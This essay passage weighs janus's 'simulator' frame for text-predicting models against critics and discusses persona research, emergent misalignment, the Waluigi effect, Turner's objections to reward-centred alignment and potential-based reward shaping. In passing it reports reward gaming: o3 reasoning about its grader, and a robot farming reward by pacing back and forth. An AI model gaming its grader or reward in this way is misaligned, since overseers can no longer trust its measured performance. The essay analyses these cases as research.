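In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus published *Simulators*, an essay about models trained only to predict text, such as GPT-3. People had been asking whether such a model was an agent, a tool or an oracle that answers questions. janus proposed that it is a simulator, and that goals belong to the characters it writes, or "simulacra". On this view, the model relates to its characters roughly as the laws of physics relate to moving objects. A good text predictor can continue a story about a chess player who wants to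 win or one who wants to lose, so we can infer little about the model from a character's goal.

The simulator frame does more than rename the model, because it and the agent frame lead to different predictions that can be stated without using either word. An agent that had adopted its training objective might steer a conversation toward text that is easy to predict, to reduce its future errors, but a simulator wouldn't. Pope's observation that GPT-3 readily helps to choose examples it will predict badly supports janus on this point.

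Critics disputed what people inferred from janus's frame. In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a predictor is not limited to the abilities of the people it predicts, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, a person can multiply two large primes and write the product followed by the primes, but a model has to factor the product to predict the primes. Others doubted that the frame still applies after a lot of reinforcement learning, because janus had written about models that only predict text, and today's commercial systems have gone through much more training than that.

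The frame also has the weakness that Shah's twitching robot illustrates for utility maximization. Any output can be attributed to some character, just as any behavior maximizes some utility function. When o3 reasons about its grader, a defender of the frame can say that o3 is playing a character who cares about graders. That explains nothing unless the defender can predict when the character will appear and what else it will do.

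Work on personas in 2025 and 2026 often fits janus's description. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on insecure code behaves as if the training had selected the kind of character who would write it. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model with two characters and used reward to choose between them. Their experiment required only the idea that one model can produce several characters, and steering a model's traits doesn't require even that. None of this work depends on the stronger claim that the model underneath has no goals. By Lakatos's standard, janus's description gets little credit for explaining emergent misalignment after other people discovered it.

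A better candidate for a real prediction comes from Cleo Nardo's 2023 essay on what she called the Waluigi effect. She used the simulator frame to argue that training a chatbot to have a good property makes it easier to bring out a character with the opposite property. The models that claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters are weak evidence for this, because they had been trained on answers that fit Hitler's biography, and the instruction may have prompted the claim simply by mentioning unexpected characters.

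### What reframing costs

Every new frame gives a field more terms to keep track of. When an imagined opponent in Turner's essay suggests letting "outer alignment" mean "what values should the AI have?", Turner refuses and asks people not to "pollute the namespace". He thinks the question is important enough to have its own name. His refusal makes sense given how often the definitions of inner and outer alignment had already changed. Chalmers notes that agreement, like disagreement, can be merely verbal, with people accepting the same sentence but meaning different things by it. This may do more damage than a verbal dispute, because nobody has a reason to check what the others mean. If two teams report that a model is "inner aligned" but define the term differently, a reader may count their reports as two pieces of evidence for one conclusion.

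Critics may also attack a position that nobody holds. Lakatos complained that the best-known version of Karl Popper's philosophy was a vulgar one that A. J. Ayer and others had invented. He called its imaginary author "Popper₀", and discussed him only because he was more famous than the real Popper. But Lakatos also thought that Popper really held a somewhat less crude view, "Popper₁", and that Thomas Kuhn was right to criticize it.

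Turner's target is probably closer to Popper₁. He says he can't speak for Christiano, but he thinks most alignment plans make many or all of the assumptions he attacks. He rejects the strong claim that developers should find a reward signal that expresses their values and that no AI can reasonably game, but he accepts the modest claim that it's usually better to reward good behavior than bad. Christiano and Hubinger hold something in between. Turner learned this partly by asking them about drafts, and a critic who skips that work can end up refuting a view nobody holds.

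A field can also lose results it still needs. The opponent in Turner's dialogue points to a large body of mathematics about reward, including Turner's own theorem on how to carry a set of optimal policies from one discount rate to another. Turner tells him to toss it out, "including that theorem we were so proud of", because knowing how to talk about a quantity doesn't make it the right one to study.

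This seems too hasty. The opponent also mentions results about reward shaping, and one of them bears directly on the trash-collecting robot that earns 0.1 for walking up to a can. If it gets nothing for backing away, it can earn any amount by walking back and forth. The known remedy is to give every position $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, such as how close it is to the can, and to pay the robot an extra reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$:

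$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), walking up to the can earns 0.1 and backing away loses 0.1, so going back and forth earns nothing overall. More generally, the extra reward doesn't change which policies are best. The theorem doesn't predict which habits the robot will form, which is what Turner wants to know. But he recommends shaping as a tool for building values, and anyone who uses it will want to know which extra rewards a robot can accumulate by walking in circles.
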